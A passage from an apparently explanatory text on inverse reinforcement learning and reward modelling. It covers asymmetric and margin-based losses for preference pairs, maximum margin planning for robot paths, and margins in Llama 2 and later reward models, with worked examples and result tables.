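They tested three language models on three sets of questions, with rewards at the last token, at every fifteenth token or at every token. In seven of the nine settings, the best of these three versions beat supervised fine-tuning. On school mathematics problems, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters answered 85.8 per cent correctly with a reward at the last token, against 70.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 38.4 per cent with a reward at every token. Detailed rewards help locate the step where an argument goes wrong, but the researchers found them harder to optimise reliably.

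## Charging more for a wrong order

Joselowitz and colleagues use neither the hinge loss nor the logistic loss. In their pairs, o+ is a non-toxic output of a language model after RLHF, and o− is a toxic output of the same model before it. Their reward is linear in the model's embedding, R(o) = w·h(o) + b, and they fit it by minimising

L(x) = −x for x > 0, and L(x) = −2x for x < 0

where x is the score difference R(o+) − R(o−). A pair in the right order with x = 3 adds −3 to the total loss, and a pair in the wrong order with x = −3 adds 6. Joselowitz and colleagues say that this heavier penalty makes the reward more sensitive to undesirable behaviour.

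### The origin of the loss

The formula is the penalty p(x) from Ng and Russell's linear programs with its sign reversed, so minimising L is the same as maximising p. Here x is the difference between the scores of two texts, rather than between the values of two actions or policies.

Joselowitz and colleagues cite *Max-Margin Contrastive Learning* (Shah, Sra and colleagues, 2021) for the loss, but that paper does not contain it. Shah, Sra and colleagues train image models without labels. They treat altered copies of one photograph as positives and all other photographs as negatives, and use a support vector machine to find the negatives hardest to distinguish from the positives. They mention a hinge loss with a margin t that a researcher has to tune by hand, and they use a penalty C on the slack. Unlike the hinge loss, L keeps falling as the score difference grows.

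C does not have the same effect as the factor of 2, because it scales all slack equally and does not change how much a wrongly ordered pair counts relative to a correctly ordered one.

### A difference of means and a surcharge

With a general factor c ≥ 1 in place of 2, we can write the loss as

L(x) = −x + (c − 1) max(0, −x)

For x = −3 and c = 2, this gives 3 + 3 = 6, as before. The term −x applies to every pair. The other term, which is nonzero only for wrongly ordered pairs, is the hinge loss with a required margin of zero, multiplied by c − 1.

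Let d_n = h(o_n+) − h(o_n−) be the feature difference of pair n. The offset b cancels, so the score difference is w·d_n, and the total loss over all pairs is

−w·Σ_n d_n + (c − 1) Σ_n max(0, −w·d_n)

The sum of the d_n is the number of pairs times the difference between the mean features of the preferred outputs and the mean features of the rejected ones. If c = 1, a wrong order gets no extra penalty, and the best w with a norm of 1 points along this difference. The pairing then has no effect, so shuffling the rejected outputs among the prompts would give the same reward.

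Apprenticeship learning can give the same answer. In the first round of Abbeel and Ng's loop, the list contains one policy, and the quadratic program returns weights in the direction of μ_E − μ₀. These are the weights for c = 1 if the expert always produces outputs like the preferred ones and the listed policy always produces outputs like the rejected ones. The surcharge then corrects these weights using the individual pairs.

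The total loss usually has no minimum. Doubling w doubles every score difference and so doubles the loss. If some w makes the total negative, scaling it up lowers the loss without limit. This happens whenever the data are separable, because any w that orders every pair correctly makes the total negative. If no w makes the total negative, the best choice is w = 0, which gives every output the same score.

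Bounding the weights solves the first of these problems, as it did in Ng and Russell's programs. Joselowitz and colleagues include a norm bound of 1 in their pseudocode for a loop over policies but do not include one with the loss on pairs.

### Two more letters to the landlord

Suppose the tenant from the previous section judges two new pairs of letters. In pair D, the preferred letter has three more relevant facts and the same number of polite phrases, so the feature difference is (3, 0). In pair E, the preferred letter has one fewer relevant fact and one more polite phrase, so the difference is (−1, 1). Let w have a norm of at most 1.

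With c = 1, the differences add up to (2, 1), and the best weights are (0.894, 0.447). The score difference is 2.68 for pair D but −0.894 + 0.447 = −0.447 for pair E, so in pair E the reward gives a higher score to the letter that the tenant rejected.

With c = 2, pair E counts double while it is in the wrong order, so the best direction would be (3, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (1, 2). But those weights put pair E in the right order, where it counts only once and the best direction is (2, 1) again. The optimum lies between the two, at (0.707, 0.707), where pair E is tied. The total loss there is −2.12, compared with −1.79 for weights in either of the other directions.

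A larger factor would not break the tie, because every c of 1.5 or more gives the same weights. Researchers who replace constraints with penalties rely on the solution staying the same once the penalty is large enough. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains agents under safety constraints by adding κ·max(0, violation) to the objective. It proves that the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the penalised objective once κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier measures how much the objective would improve if a constraint were slightly relaxed. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses multipliers to decide how large its hinge penalties must be so that violating a constraint never improves the penalised objective.

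In the tenant's example, the constraint is that pair E must not be in the wrong order. Its multiplier is 0.5, so the extra penalty c − 1 must be at least 0.5, which again gives c ≥ 1.5. On separable data with a large enough c, minimizing the loss therefore selects the reward with the largest average score difference among those that put no pair in the wrong order, with ties allowed.

They do not satisfy the constraint that Joselowitz and colleagues set out to impose, which is R(o+) − R(o−) ≥ δ for a positive margin δ. Scaling up the weights does not help, because a score difference of zero stays zero. The constraint is easy to meet here. Maximising the smaller of the two score differences gives weights of (0.243, 0.970), under which both pairs have a score difference of 0.728. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which also applies IRL to language models, enforces a constant margin directly on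 o+ and o−, which also rules out ties. The printed loss has no δ, but Joselowitz and colleagues list a minimum margin among their training settings, so their code may use a different formula.

The table compares the results. All the weights are proportional to (3, 0) + r(−1, 1), where r is the influence of pair E relative to pair D.

| Method | Weights | Score difference, pair D | Score difference, pair E | Relative influence r |
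|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | (0.894, 0.447) | 2.68 | −0.45 | 1 |
| c = 1.25 | (0.814, 0.581) | 2.44 | −0.23 | 1.25 |
| c = 1.5 or more | (0.707, 0.707) | 2.12 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Logistic loss, norm 1 | (0.462, 0.887) | 1.38 | 0.43 | 1.97 |
| Largest minimum margin | (0.243, 0.970) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2.4 |

Under the asymmetric loss, a correctly ordered pair has an influence of 1, a wrongly ordered pair has an influence of c, and only a tied pair can have an influence between the two. Pair E has a positive score difference only if r is above 1.5, but the pair is then correctly ordered and its influence drops to 1. No value of c can therefore produce the weights in the last two rows.

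### Pairs that never drop out

The hinge and logistic losses avoid this problem because they reduce the influence of easy pairs. At a score difference of 5, the size of the slope is zero for the hinge loss with M = 1, about 0.007 for the logistic loss, and 1 for L. With L, thousands of easy pairs in a large data set could keep moving the weights towards the difference of means long after the reward had ordered those pairs correctly.

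The tenant's original three pairs show the same effect without any errors. Their feature differences were (0, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 1), which add up to (5, 1). Weights in this direction order all three pairs correctly, so the extra penalty never applies and the factor c makes no difference. The reward gives a fact five times the weight of a polite phrase, mostly because of pair C, which was the easiest of the three. The max-margin solution does not depend on pair C and gives the two features equal weight. With weights of norm 1, its smallest score difference is 0.707, compared with 0.196 for the asymmetric loss.

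The logistic loss is also asymmetric, although it has no factor to choose. It is e^x times as steep at −x as at x. For a score difference of 2, the ratio is about 7.4. The ratio exceeds 2 for score differences above about 0.69, and exceeds 10 for those above about 2.3. L is therefore more asymmetric than the logistic loss only for pairs that are nearly tied.

Without a bound on w, the losses also behave differently during training. Suppose an algorithm fits the tenant's pairs D and E by gradient descent with c = 2 and a step size of 0.1, starting from zero weights. (The printed formula does not define the slope at x = 0, so this example uses 1.) The first step gives weights of (0.2, 0.1), which put pair E in the wrong order. The second step adds 0.1 × (1, 2), giving (0.3, 0.3), where pair E is tied. The cycle then repeats, adding (0.3, 0.3) every two steps. After 1,000 steps, the weights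 are (150, 150) and pair D has a score difference of 450, but pair E is still tied.

With the logistic loss, the weights would also grow forever, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and their direction would approach (0.243, 0.970). With the asymmetric loss, the size of the reward depends largely on when the researcher stops training. The size doesn't change the order of the outputs, but it does affect a later round of RLHF, which weighs the reward against a penalty for changing the model. If the reward is ten times as large and the researcher doesn't adjust the penalty, the penalty counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward.

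### When raters disagree

So far the tenant has been the only judge. Suppose instead that many people compare the two letters in one pair, and that a share e of them prefer o−. If the reward gives o+ the higher score, with x > 0, the average loss is

(1 − e)(−x) + e·c·x = x(e(1 + c) − 1)

This falls as x grows only if e is below 1/(1 + c). By the same calculation, ranking o− higher lowers the loss only if e is above c/(1 + c). Between these two values, any nonzero score difference raises the loss, so the best difference is zero.

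With c = 2, the learned reward ranks one item above the other only if more than two-thirds of the raters prefer it. With c = 10, more than ten out of eleven must prefer it. If exactly ten of eleven raters prefer the politer letter, a score difference of 1 gains 10 from the majority and loses 10 from the one dissenter, so giving both letters the same score does equally well. The one-third limit on the hiker's violations in Ng and Russell's second algorithm is the same rule with c = 2.

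The next table shows the best score difference for a single pair at four levels of agreement, when the difference must lie between −5 and 5.

| Raters who prefer o+ | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 10 | Hinge loss, M = 1 | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.94 |

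Under the asymmetric loss, the score difference jumps from zero to the bound when agreement passes the threshold, whereas under the logistic loss it rises gradually with the size of the majority.

Some data sets also let raters say that they have no preference. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the usual treatment, which gives each output a label of one half and uses a cross-entropy loss. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. The asymmetric loss has the same optimum if c is above 1, since its value for such a pair is (c − 1)|x|/2, where x is the score difference. If c = 1, this value is always zero and the pair has no influence. The hinge loss for such a pair is constant when x is between −M and M, so it does not distinguish equal scores from moderately different ones.

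In real data the pairs share one set of weights, so a disputed pair need not end up tied, because other pairs may determine its order. But across the whole data set, a reward does better than w = 0 only if the score differences of its correctly ordered pairs add up to more than c times those of its wrongly ordered pairs. Suppose the correct pairs add up to 90 and the wrong ones to 10. With c = 2, the total loss is −90 + 20 = −70, which is better than the loss of 0 from scoring every output the same. With c = 10, the loss is −90 + 100 = 10, which is worse. If no other weights give a ratio above ten to one, the optimum is the zero reward that max-margin methods were supposed to rule out. This matters in practice because Joselowitz and colleagues report penalty factors of 5 and 10 for their experiments with larger data sets, even though the formula has a 2.

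Shah and colleagues faced a related trade-off with their constant C. Some of their negatives are false, because another photograph may show the same kind of object as the positives. A large C puts strong pressure on the model to separate such images from the positives. In one test they trained with an infinite C for 25 epochs (passes through the data) and then lowered it to a fixed value for another 75. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 73.8 per cent with C = 0.1, 81.3 per cent with C = 10 and 79.4 per cent if C stayed infinite. On CIFAR-100, another image set, accuracy levelled off at about 55 per cent from C = 10 onwards. Too small a penalty on errors clearly did harm, but the evidence that too large a penalty does harm is weaker, since it rests on a difference of about two points on one data set.

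### Does the surcharge target toxicity?

The heavier penalty doesn't imply the extra sensitivity to undesirable behaviour that Joselowitz and colleagues claim. Every wrongly ordered pair contains one toxic output and one non-toxic output, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss is therefore the same whether the reward scored the toxic output too high or the non-toxic one too low. Lowering the toxic output's score by 1 reduces the loss by as much as raising the other's by 1.

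The loss also does not determine which individual outputs count as toxic. Suppose a reward gives two toxic sentences scores of 1 and 3 and two harmless sentences scores of 4 and 6, so that every toxic-harmless pair is in the right order. If a researcher classifies sentences with negative scores as toxic, all four count as harmless. Subtracting 3.5 from every score makes the classification perfect, and subtracting 7 makes all four count as toxic. The loss is the same in all three cases because the offset b cancels in every pair, so neither the data nor the factor c can determine b.

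The measured error rates are consistent with this. On test sentences, the reward from Joselowitz and colleagues' smaller model, fitted with a factor of 5, correctly classified 50 per cent of the toxic ones and 99.2 per cent of the harmless ones. The reward from the larger model, fitted with a factor of 10, correctly classified 95.2 per cent and 74.0 per cent. The larger model's higher detection rate may not be due to the higher factor, because the two models also differ in size and embeddings, and a different offset could have changed either detection rate. Isolating the effect of the factor would require fitting the same model again with c = 1 and comparing the two rewards at the same false-alarm rate. Joselowitz and colleagues report no comparison with a symmetric loss.

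The extra penalty for a wrong order could still help to detect some kinds of toxicity. If most toxic sentences contain swear words, the difference of means will mainly reflect swearing, and a politely worded threat may score higher than a harmless reply. The penalty then gives more weight to whatever distinguishes the threat from the reply. But if a friendly message full of swear words scores below a mild insult, correcting that order makes swearing lower the reward by less. Which effect is larger depends on the pairs that the difference of means gets wrong.

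When raters disagree, a larger factor can make the reward less sensitive. Suppose 85 per cent of raters find one remark more offensive than another. If the reward is fitted to this pair alone, the two scores differ by the largest permitted amount with c = 5 and are equal with c = 10. A developer who raised the factor from 5 to 10 to be stricter about toxicity would remove the distinction between the two remarks.

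*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared symmetric and asymmetric models, though of a different kind. Its raters use grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", and the model learns how large a score difference each grade requires. In the symmetric version, a grade requires the same difference whichever output is better. The asymmetric version learns separate thresholds for the two directions, because psychologists have found that people often react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. The symmetric version often did better in the experiments, but this does not show that raters lack this bias, because the symmetric version also has fewer parameters to estimate.

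A loss that targeted toxic outputs would have to score them individually. Shah and colleagues' formulation has separate hinge terms for positives and negatives, with the same penalty on both. One could apply this form to texts, with non-toxic outputs as positives and toxic ones as negatives, and multiply only the toxic terms by 5. A toxic sentence on the wrong side of the cut-off would then add more to the loss than a harmless sentence equally far on the wrong side. The offset would no longer cancel, and training could shift it to catch more toxic sentences, though it would also raise more false alarms.

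## How large the margin should be

The factor c sets the penalty for a wrong order. The margin M, chosen separately, sets how far ahead the preferred policy or output must be. If the margin is the same for all alternatives, a path that differs from the expert's in a single step must score as far below it as a completely different path. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) requires a larger margin over paths that differ more from the expert's. Later work on preference pairs has similarly let the margin depend on how strongly a rater prefers one output.

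### A margin for every path

Ratliff and colleagues worked on outdoor robots. The robot's perception system describes each patch of ground by features such as height, colour and vegetation, and a planner then finds the path across the map with the lowest total cost. The researchers wanted to learn the cost of each kind of ground, which is a negative reward, from paths that a teacher had chosen, rather than set it by hand.

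Each example i has its own map, start and goal, and an expert path y_i. Let f_i(y) be the feature totals along a path y, and let the loss L_i(y) measure how much y differs from y_i. The simplest loss counts the cells on y that the expert did not visit. Maximum margin planning looks for the weights that

minimise ½‖w‖² + (γ/n) Σ_i β_i ζ_i

subject to w·f_i(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ w·f_i(y) + L_i(y) for every path y on map i

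Here ζ_i is the slack of example i, n is the number of examples, γ weights the slack relative to the norm, and β_i corrects for path length. Apart from the slack, the expert's path must beat each alternative by that alternative's own loss.

Suppose there are three paths to a goal. The expert's path stays on asphalt, which has no features, so it scores 0. Path A is the same except that it crosses one cell of grass, so it scores w_grass. Path B replaces ten of the asphalt cells with gravel, so it scores 10w_gravel.

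With a fixed margin of 1, w_grass must be at most −1 and w_gravel at most −0.1, so the shortest weight vector is (−1, −0.1). These weights penalize grass ten times as heavily as gravel, although the expert avoided both and never had to choose between them. With the scaled margin, the expert's path must outscore path A by at least 1 and path B by at least 10, so the shortest weight vector is (−1, −1).

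The two rewards lead to different choices on a new map where a fallen tree blocks the asphalt and the robot has to cross either one cell of grass or five cells of gravel. Under the fixed margin, the robot crosses the gravel, which scores −0.5 against −1 for the grass. Under the scaled margin, it crosses the grass, which scores −1 against −5 for the gravel. The expert has not shown which choice is right, but gravel has a small penalty under the fixed margin only because path B happened to contain a lot of it.

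Scaling also helps with policies that copy the expert almost all the time, which make any fixed margin impossible to satisfy. Path B has a loss of 10, so a policy that takes it in one run out of 1,000 and otherwise follows the expert has an expected loss of 10/1,000 = 0.01. Its score therefore only has to be at least 0.01 below the expert's. The gap between its score and the expert's is a thousandth of the gap for path B, so it meets its requirement whenever path B does.

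### Planning with a bonus

A map of any useful size has too many paths to list, but only one constraint determines the slack for each example, the one for the path with the highest w·f_i(y) + L_i(y). The loss adds up over cells just as the reward does, so an ordinary planner can find this path if each cell that the expert avoided carries a small bonus, a method called loss-augmented planning. The bonus raises the scores of bad paths, and the slack is zero only if the expert's path still scores at least as high as every other path.

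The slack is never larger than it needs to be, so we can write the whole problem as a single function to minimise:

(1/n) Σ_i β_i [ max_y ( w·f_i(y) + L_i(y) ) − w·f_i(y_i) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

This is the hinge loss with a different margin for each path. Multiplying the objective by a constant has moved the weighting from γ to λ. The function has kinks wherever two paths tie for the maximum, and at a kink there is no gradient. The subgradient method gets around this by using the slope that belongs to any one of the tied paths. If y*_i is the path that the planner returns with the bonus, each step is

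w ← w − α [ (1/n) Σ_i β_i ( f_i(y*_i) − f_i(y_i) ) + λw ]

where α is the step size. The step lowers the weight of any feature that the planner's path contains more of than the expert's.

In the example with three paths, suppose the weights start at zero, α = 0.1, and there is no norm penalty. With the bonus, the expert's path scores 0, path A scores 1 and path B scores 10. The planner returns path B, and its ten gravel cells lower the gravel weight to −1. Path B now scores −10 + 10 = 0, so the planner returns path A, and the grass weight falls by 0.1. After nine more steps the weights are (−1, −1), and the expert's path ties with the other two even with their bonuses. Without the bonus, the planner would have returned the expert's path as soon as the grass weight reached −0.1, and learning would have stopped.

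Ratliff and colleagues also gave a version for standard quadratic programming software, with one constraint for each combination of a state, an action and an example. A map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with eight moves per cell would need eight million constraints per example. The subgradient method needs only a fast planner. With a constant step size it quickly gets near the best weights, and with steps that shrink as 1/t it reaches them, though more slowly.

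A robot can also learn from one new map at a time, finding out the correct path after each attempt. If some fixed weights meet every margin, the robot's total loss over n maps grows no faster than √(n(1 + ln n)), so its average loss falls towards zero. This result depends on the scaled margin. If every wrong path had a loss of 1, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map.

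### From satellite images to routes

In Ratliff and colleagues' experiments, the robot could move from each cell to any of its eight neighbours. For the first test, they divided a satellite image into five colour classes and gave the method a single example path. When the example followed a road, the learned costs produced paths along roads in a different part of the image, and when it kept to the trees, they produced paths that kept to the trees there too. The features and the algorithm were the same both times, so the difference came from the example.

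The second test used laser measurements from a helicopter. On new ground, the learned paths were efficient, stayed on roads, and avoided buildings and grass, even where they did not match the teacher's path exactly. The researchers compared this with two other approaches, one of which was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move from the surrounding features. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time but, unsurprisingly, its paths were poor. Even at 85 per cent, the chance of getting 20 moves right in a row is only about 4 per cent if the errors are independent.

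In the other approach, a person labeled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from these labels. The person knew how the planner worked and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced. The resulting costs looked sensible, but the paths were still significantly worse. Small errors in relative costs can change which path a planner chooses, and only the methods that train through the planner account for this. Ratliff and colleagues mostly present these results as maps, with one plot of the loss on new terrain, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

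### When no route is clearly better

Ziebart and colleagues argued that maximum margin planning has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than every alternative. They expected this to happen often, because people make mistakes and the planner's model may leave out some of what people respond to.

Slack solves part of this problem. If the cyclist takes the canal on nine mornings and the main road on the tenth, no reward satisfies all ten constraints, but with slack the program still has a solution. The learned reward favors the canal because violating one constraint adds a smaller penalty than violating nine.

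But slack works less well when the choices are more evenly spread. Suppose she takes the canal on 40 per cent of mornings, and the main road and the park on 30 per cent each. Let each route have its own weight, and let the loss between any two routes be 1. If the canal scores D more than the others, with D between 0 and 1, a canal morning needs slack of 1 − D and any other morning needs 1 + D. The average is

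0.4(1 − D) + 0.6(1 + D) = 1 + 0.2D

which is smallest at D = 0. The program gives all three routes the same score, although she clearly has a favourite. With a share of p for the canal, the average is 1 + (1 − 2p)D, so the canal gets a higher score only if she takes it on more than half of all mornings. In that case it gets the full margin of 1, if the norm penalty is small, whether p is 51 or 99 per cent. (Squaring the slack, as the researchers did in their experiments, makes the lead rise gradually as 2p − 1, but it is still zero when no route has a majority.) Maximum-entropy IRL would put the canal ahead by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

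A drawback of squaring the slack is that one careless path can have a large effect on the weights, because a demonstration that needs ten times as much slack as another adds a hundred times as much to the objective.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the methods on routes that 25 taxi drivers took in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments. The features described each road's type, speed and number of lanes, as well as the turns, but not the traffic on the day. The researchers fitted each model on a fifth of the trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their starting points and destinations.

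| Prediction | Share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The objection is right in that the probabilistic method did better on noisy data, by a statistically significant difference. Maximum margin planning was still useful despite the noise, improving on the fastest route by about three points. However, it cannot estimate how likely a route is, which some applications need, such as warning drivers about trouble on a road they may take.

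### Margins from ratings

With preference pairs, nobody has to count cells to decide which differences are large, because the raters can report it. When Meta developed its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, raters chose between two answers and also graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, the reward model's loss was

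−log σ(x − m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the score difference, and m is a margin that depends on the grade. With m = 0 this is the usual logistic loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that one set of margins Meta tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Subtracting the margin m from the score difference x shifts the loss curve to the right. The slope at x has magnitude σ(m − x), so at the same score difference, a pair with a larger margin has more influence on the weights. *APLOT* (2025), which also puts a margin inside the logistic loss, points out that this influence fades once x passes the margin but never drops to zero, whereas it would with the hinge loss.

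The table shows the influence of a pair with a score difference of 1. The last column gives the accuracy of Meta's final helpfulness reward model on test pairs of each grade.

| Grade | Margin m | Influence at x = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.88 | 80.7% |
| Better | 2 | 0.73 | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.50 | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.27 | 54.7% |

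These accuracies do not measure the effect of the margin, because close pairs are harder under any loss and human raters agree less about them. *Llama 2* reports that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs with clearly different outputs, which were the pairs Meta cared about most. As a side effect, the reward scores tended to split into two groups, and a larger margin made the split more pronounced.

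The score difference also no longer has its usual interpretation. Suppose three out of four raters prefer the politer of two letters, and all four call their choice significantly better. With m = 3, the best score difference rises from about 1.1 to about 3.7, from which the Bradley-Terry model would predict that 98 per cent of raters prefer the politer letter, instead of 75. The order is still correct, but anyone who converts the scores into probabilities will overestimate how much people agree.

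*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects more generally that no model of how raters choose a grade leads to this loss. The choice of 3 for "significantly better" doesn't come from the data, and a developer who adds a fifth grade has to choose the numbers again. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the symmetric version of the paper's method, with learned thresholds, beat fixed margins in five of six combinations of base model and training data and tied in the sixth. On RM-Bench, another test, it did better in four and worse in two. Learning the margins therefore seems to help, but not every time.

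Some researchers multiply the loss by a factor based on the grade and also call this factor a margin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss with factors of 1 for two outputs of the same quality level, 3 for adjacent levels and 10 for a good output against a bad one. A larger factor increases a pair's influence but does not require a larger score difference. Neither method had a clear advantage in the experiments of *Beyond Binary Preferences*, where multiplying did better than subtracting in five of six cases on RewardBench but worse in four of six on RM-Bench.

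### Margins without ratings

Most preference data sets record only which output won. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade part of such a data set on a scale like Meta's. Training with margins based on these grades raised accuracy from 64.3 to 65.6 per cent on the graded pairs and from 60.8 to 61.7 per cent on the full test set.

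Qin and colleagues then replaced the grades with the reward model's own scores. The method computes the average score difference μ in each batch of 128 pairs. A pair whose difference x is below μ gets the loss −log σ(x − μ), and the other pairs get the ordinary logistic loss. Qin and colleagues regard the score difference as a sign of the model's confidence, so the method requires a larger difference for pairs where confidence is low. They tested it with five language models on six data sets, including HH, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers.

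| Base model | Accuracy on HH, no margin | Accuracy on HH, batch margin | Average gain on six data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 58.9% | 65.2% | 2.1 points |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 69.4% | 70.0% | 0.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 67.6% | 68.5% | 0.9 points |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.4% | 68.7% | 1.1 points |
| Llama-7B | 71.7% | 72.0% | 0.4 points |

Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the margin had no effect. But most of the gains are small, and the researchers give no error bars. One test set has only 952 pairs, so an accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The largest model gained the least on average, and the researchers warn that the benefit may level off as models grow.

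The reason the method works is less clear. Qin and colleagues say that margins reduce the effect of noisy labels, but the formula increases the effect of at least some of them. Suppose μ = 2 and a rater clicked on the wrong answer, so the model gives the pair a score difference of −2. If μ is treated as a constant, the batch margin raises the pair's influence from 0.88 to 0.98. The influence of a correctly labelled pair with a difference of 0.5 rises more, from 0.38 to 0.82. The method mainly gives extra weight to pairs with close model scores, whether or not people found them close. It uses no information about how strongly people preferred one answer to the other.

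Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, collect that information without a rating scale. Two people who agree on the better answer often give it different scores, so the researchers instead propose to ask which of two preferences is stronger. In the tenant's case, the question would be whether she prefers the winning letter in pair C more strongly than the winning letter in pair A. If she does, pair C should have the larger score difference. Pair A's current difference then serves as the margin for pair C:

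−log σ(x_strong − m), where m = x_weak, limited to the range from 0 to M_max

The algorithm treats m as a fixed number when it updates the weights. Otherwise it could also reduce the loss by lowering x_weak, even far enough to reverse the weaker preference. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits m to at most M_max and computes it with a slowly changing copy of the model. Chittepu and colleagues applied this to DPO.

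A set of 1,000 pairs allows almost 500,000 such comparisons, but the researchers found that two per pair were enough and that too many made the results worse. They chose the comparisons in two ways. Balanced sampling compares every pair with two weaker ones, so each pair is the stronger equally often. Random sampling draws two pairs at a time, so the algorithm usually increases the score difference of pairs with strong preferences.

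The first experiment used comparisons from UltraFeedback, a data set of answers scored by language models. The table shows results for a Llama model with three billion parameters. The win rates are against the model trained without a margin, with another reward model as the judge. AlpacaEval is a separate test of answers, and its scores here are corrected for answer length.

| Margin | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate | AlpacaEval |
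|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | not applicable | 11.7% |
| Fixed at 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Difference in UltraFeedback scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss multiplied by that difference | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Learned, balanced sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Learned, random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Balanced sampling raised accuracy by almost nine points but did not produce the best answers. It got more of the weak preferences right but also got more of the strong ones wrong, and accuracy counts both equally. Random sampling had the lowest accuracy in the table and the highest win rate. A developer who chose by accuracy on held-out pairs would therefore have picked the wrong method for generating text.

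The win rate of random sampling is hardly distinguishable from the 61.3 per cent for margins taken directly from the scores, since each has an uncertainty of about one point. This is still a good result because the learned margins used only comparisons. But those comparisons came from the same scores and contained no errors, whereas human answers would contain some. The judge was also trained on UltraFeedback, and its verdicts matched those of GPT-4.1-mini on only 69 per cent of prompts.

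In a more realistic test, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare the preferences, using 5,000 pairs. Random sampling again had no real advantage in accuracy, at 63.0 per cent against 62.8 without a margin, and multiplying the loss did better at 64.0. Its win rate was 62.2 per cent, compared with 56.9 for the score differences. Neither experiment used human raters, so neither tested whether people can compare preferences more consistently than they can grade them.

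### When the margin is only a unit

The fixed margin of 1 left accuracy unchanged in that table. We should expect this for a linear reward with no limit on its weights. If w is the shortest weight vector that satisfies w·d_n ≥ 1 for the feature difference d_n of every pair, then 5w is the shortest one for a margin of 5. All the scores are five times as large, and the ranking is the same. The margin therefore only excludes the zero reward and sets the scale of the reward. A reward model with an unconstrained last layer can rescale its scores in much the same way.

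With slack and a fixed penalty on the norm, M does more. The objective is

½‖w‖² + C Σ_n max(0, M − w·d_n)

and substituting w = Mv turns it into

M² [ ½‖v‖² + (C/M) Σ_n max(0, 1 − v·d_n) ]

A margin of M with a slack weight of C gives the same ranking as a margin of 1 with a slack weight of C/M. Doubling M and leaving C alone therefore has the same effect on the ranking as halving C.

The tenant's pairs D and E, with feature differences of (3, 0) and (−1, 1), show how much this can matter. The table uses C = 1.

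| Margin M | Weights | Score difference, pair D | Score difference, pair E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.17, 0.67) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.33, 1) | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | (1.67, 1) | 5 | −0.67 |
| 6 or more | (2, 1) | 6 | −1 |

Up to M = 0.75, both pairs reach the margin, and changing M only rescales the reward. Above 0.75, pair E falls short of the margin, and above 3 the reward ranks it in the wrong order, so requiring a larger margin has made the ranking worse. Once M reaches 6, the hinge loss is effectively linear for both pairs, and the weights point along the difference between the mean features of preferred and rejected outputs.

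Bounding the norm of w has a similar effect. If the norm is at most 1, the largest score difference that both pairs can reach is 0.728. With a smaller M, many weights have a hinge loss of zero, so the data do not determine a unique solution. With M = 0.728, only the max-margin weights have zero loss. With M of 3 or more, neither pair's score difference can exceed M, and the solution is again the difference of means. A researcher who bounds the norm therefore has to choose M carefully, and the right value depends on the size of the features.

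Margins that differ between pairs change the ranking even without a bound or slack. The tenant's pairs A and B have feature differences of (0, 1) and (2, −1), and equal margins of 1 give facts and polite phrases the same weight, (1, 1). If she feels strongly about pair A and its margin rises to 3, the shortest solution is (2, 3), so a polite phrase is worth one and a half facts. Doubling both margins would give (4, 6) and the same ranking, so only the ratio between the margins affects the ranking here.

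With the logistic loss, the effect of the margins can also shrink as training continues. When x is well above m, −log σ(x − m) is close to e^m · e^(−x), so subtracting a margin has nearly the same effect as multiplying the pair's loss by e^m, which is about 20 for a margin of 3. A result by Soudry and colleagues implies that such factors do not change the direction that gradient descent eventually approaches when the data are separable. If pair A has a margin of 3 and pair B has none, their formulas give a weight on politeness that is 17 per cent higher than the weight on facts after 100 steps, but only 6 per cent higher after a million. Meta trained its reward models for a single pass through the data, and real ratings contradict each other, so its margins probably did affect the ranking. The size of that effect depended on when training stopped as well as on the margin values of 3, 2, 1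 and 0.

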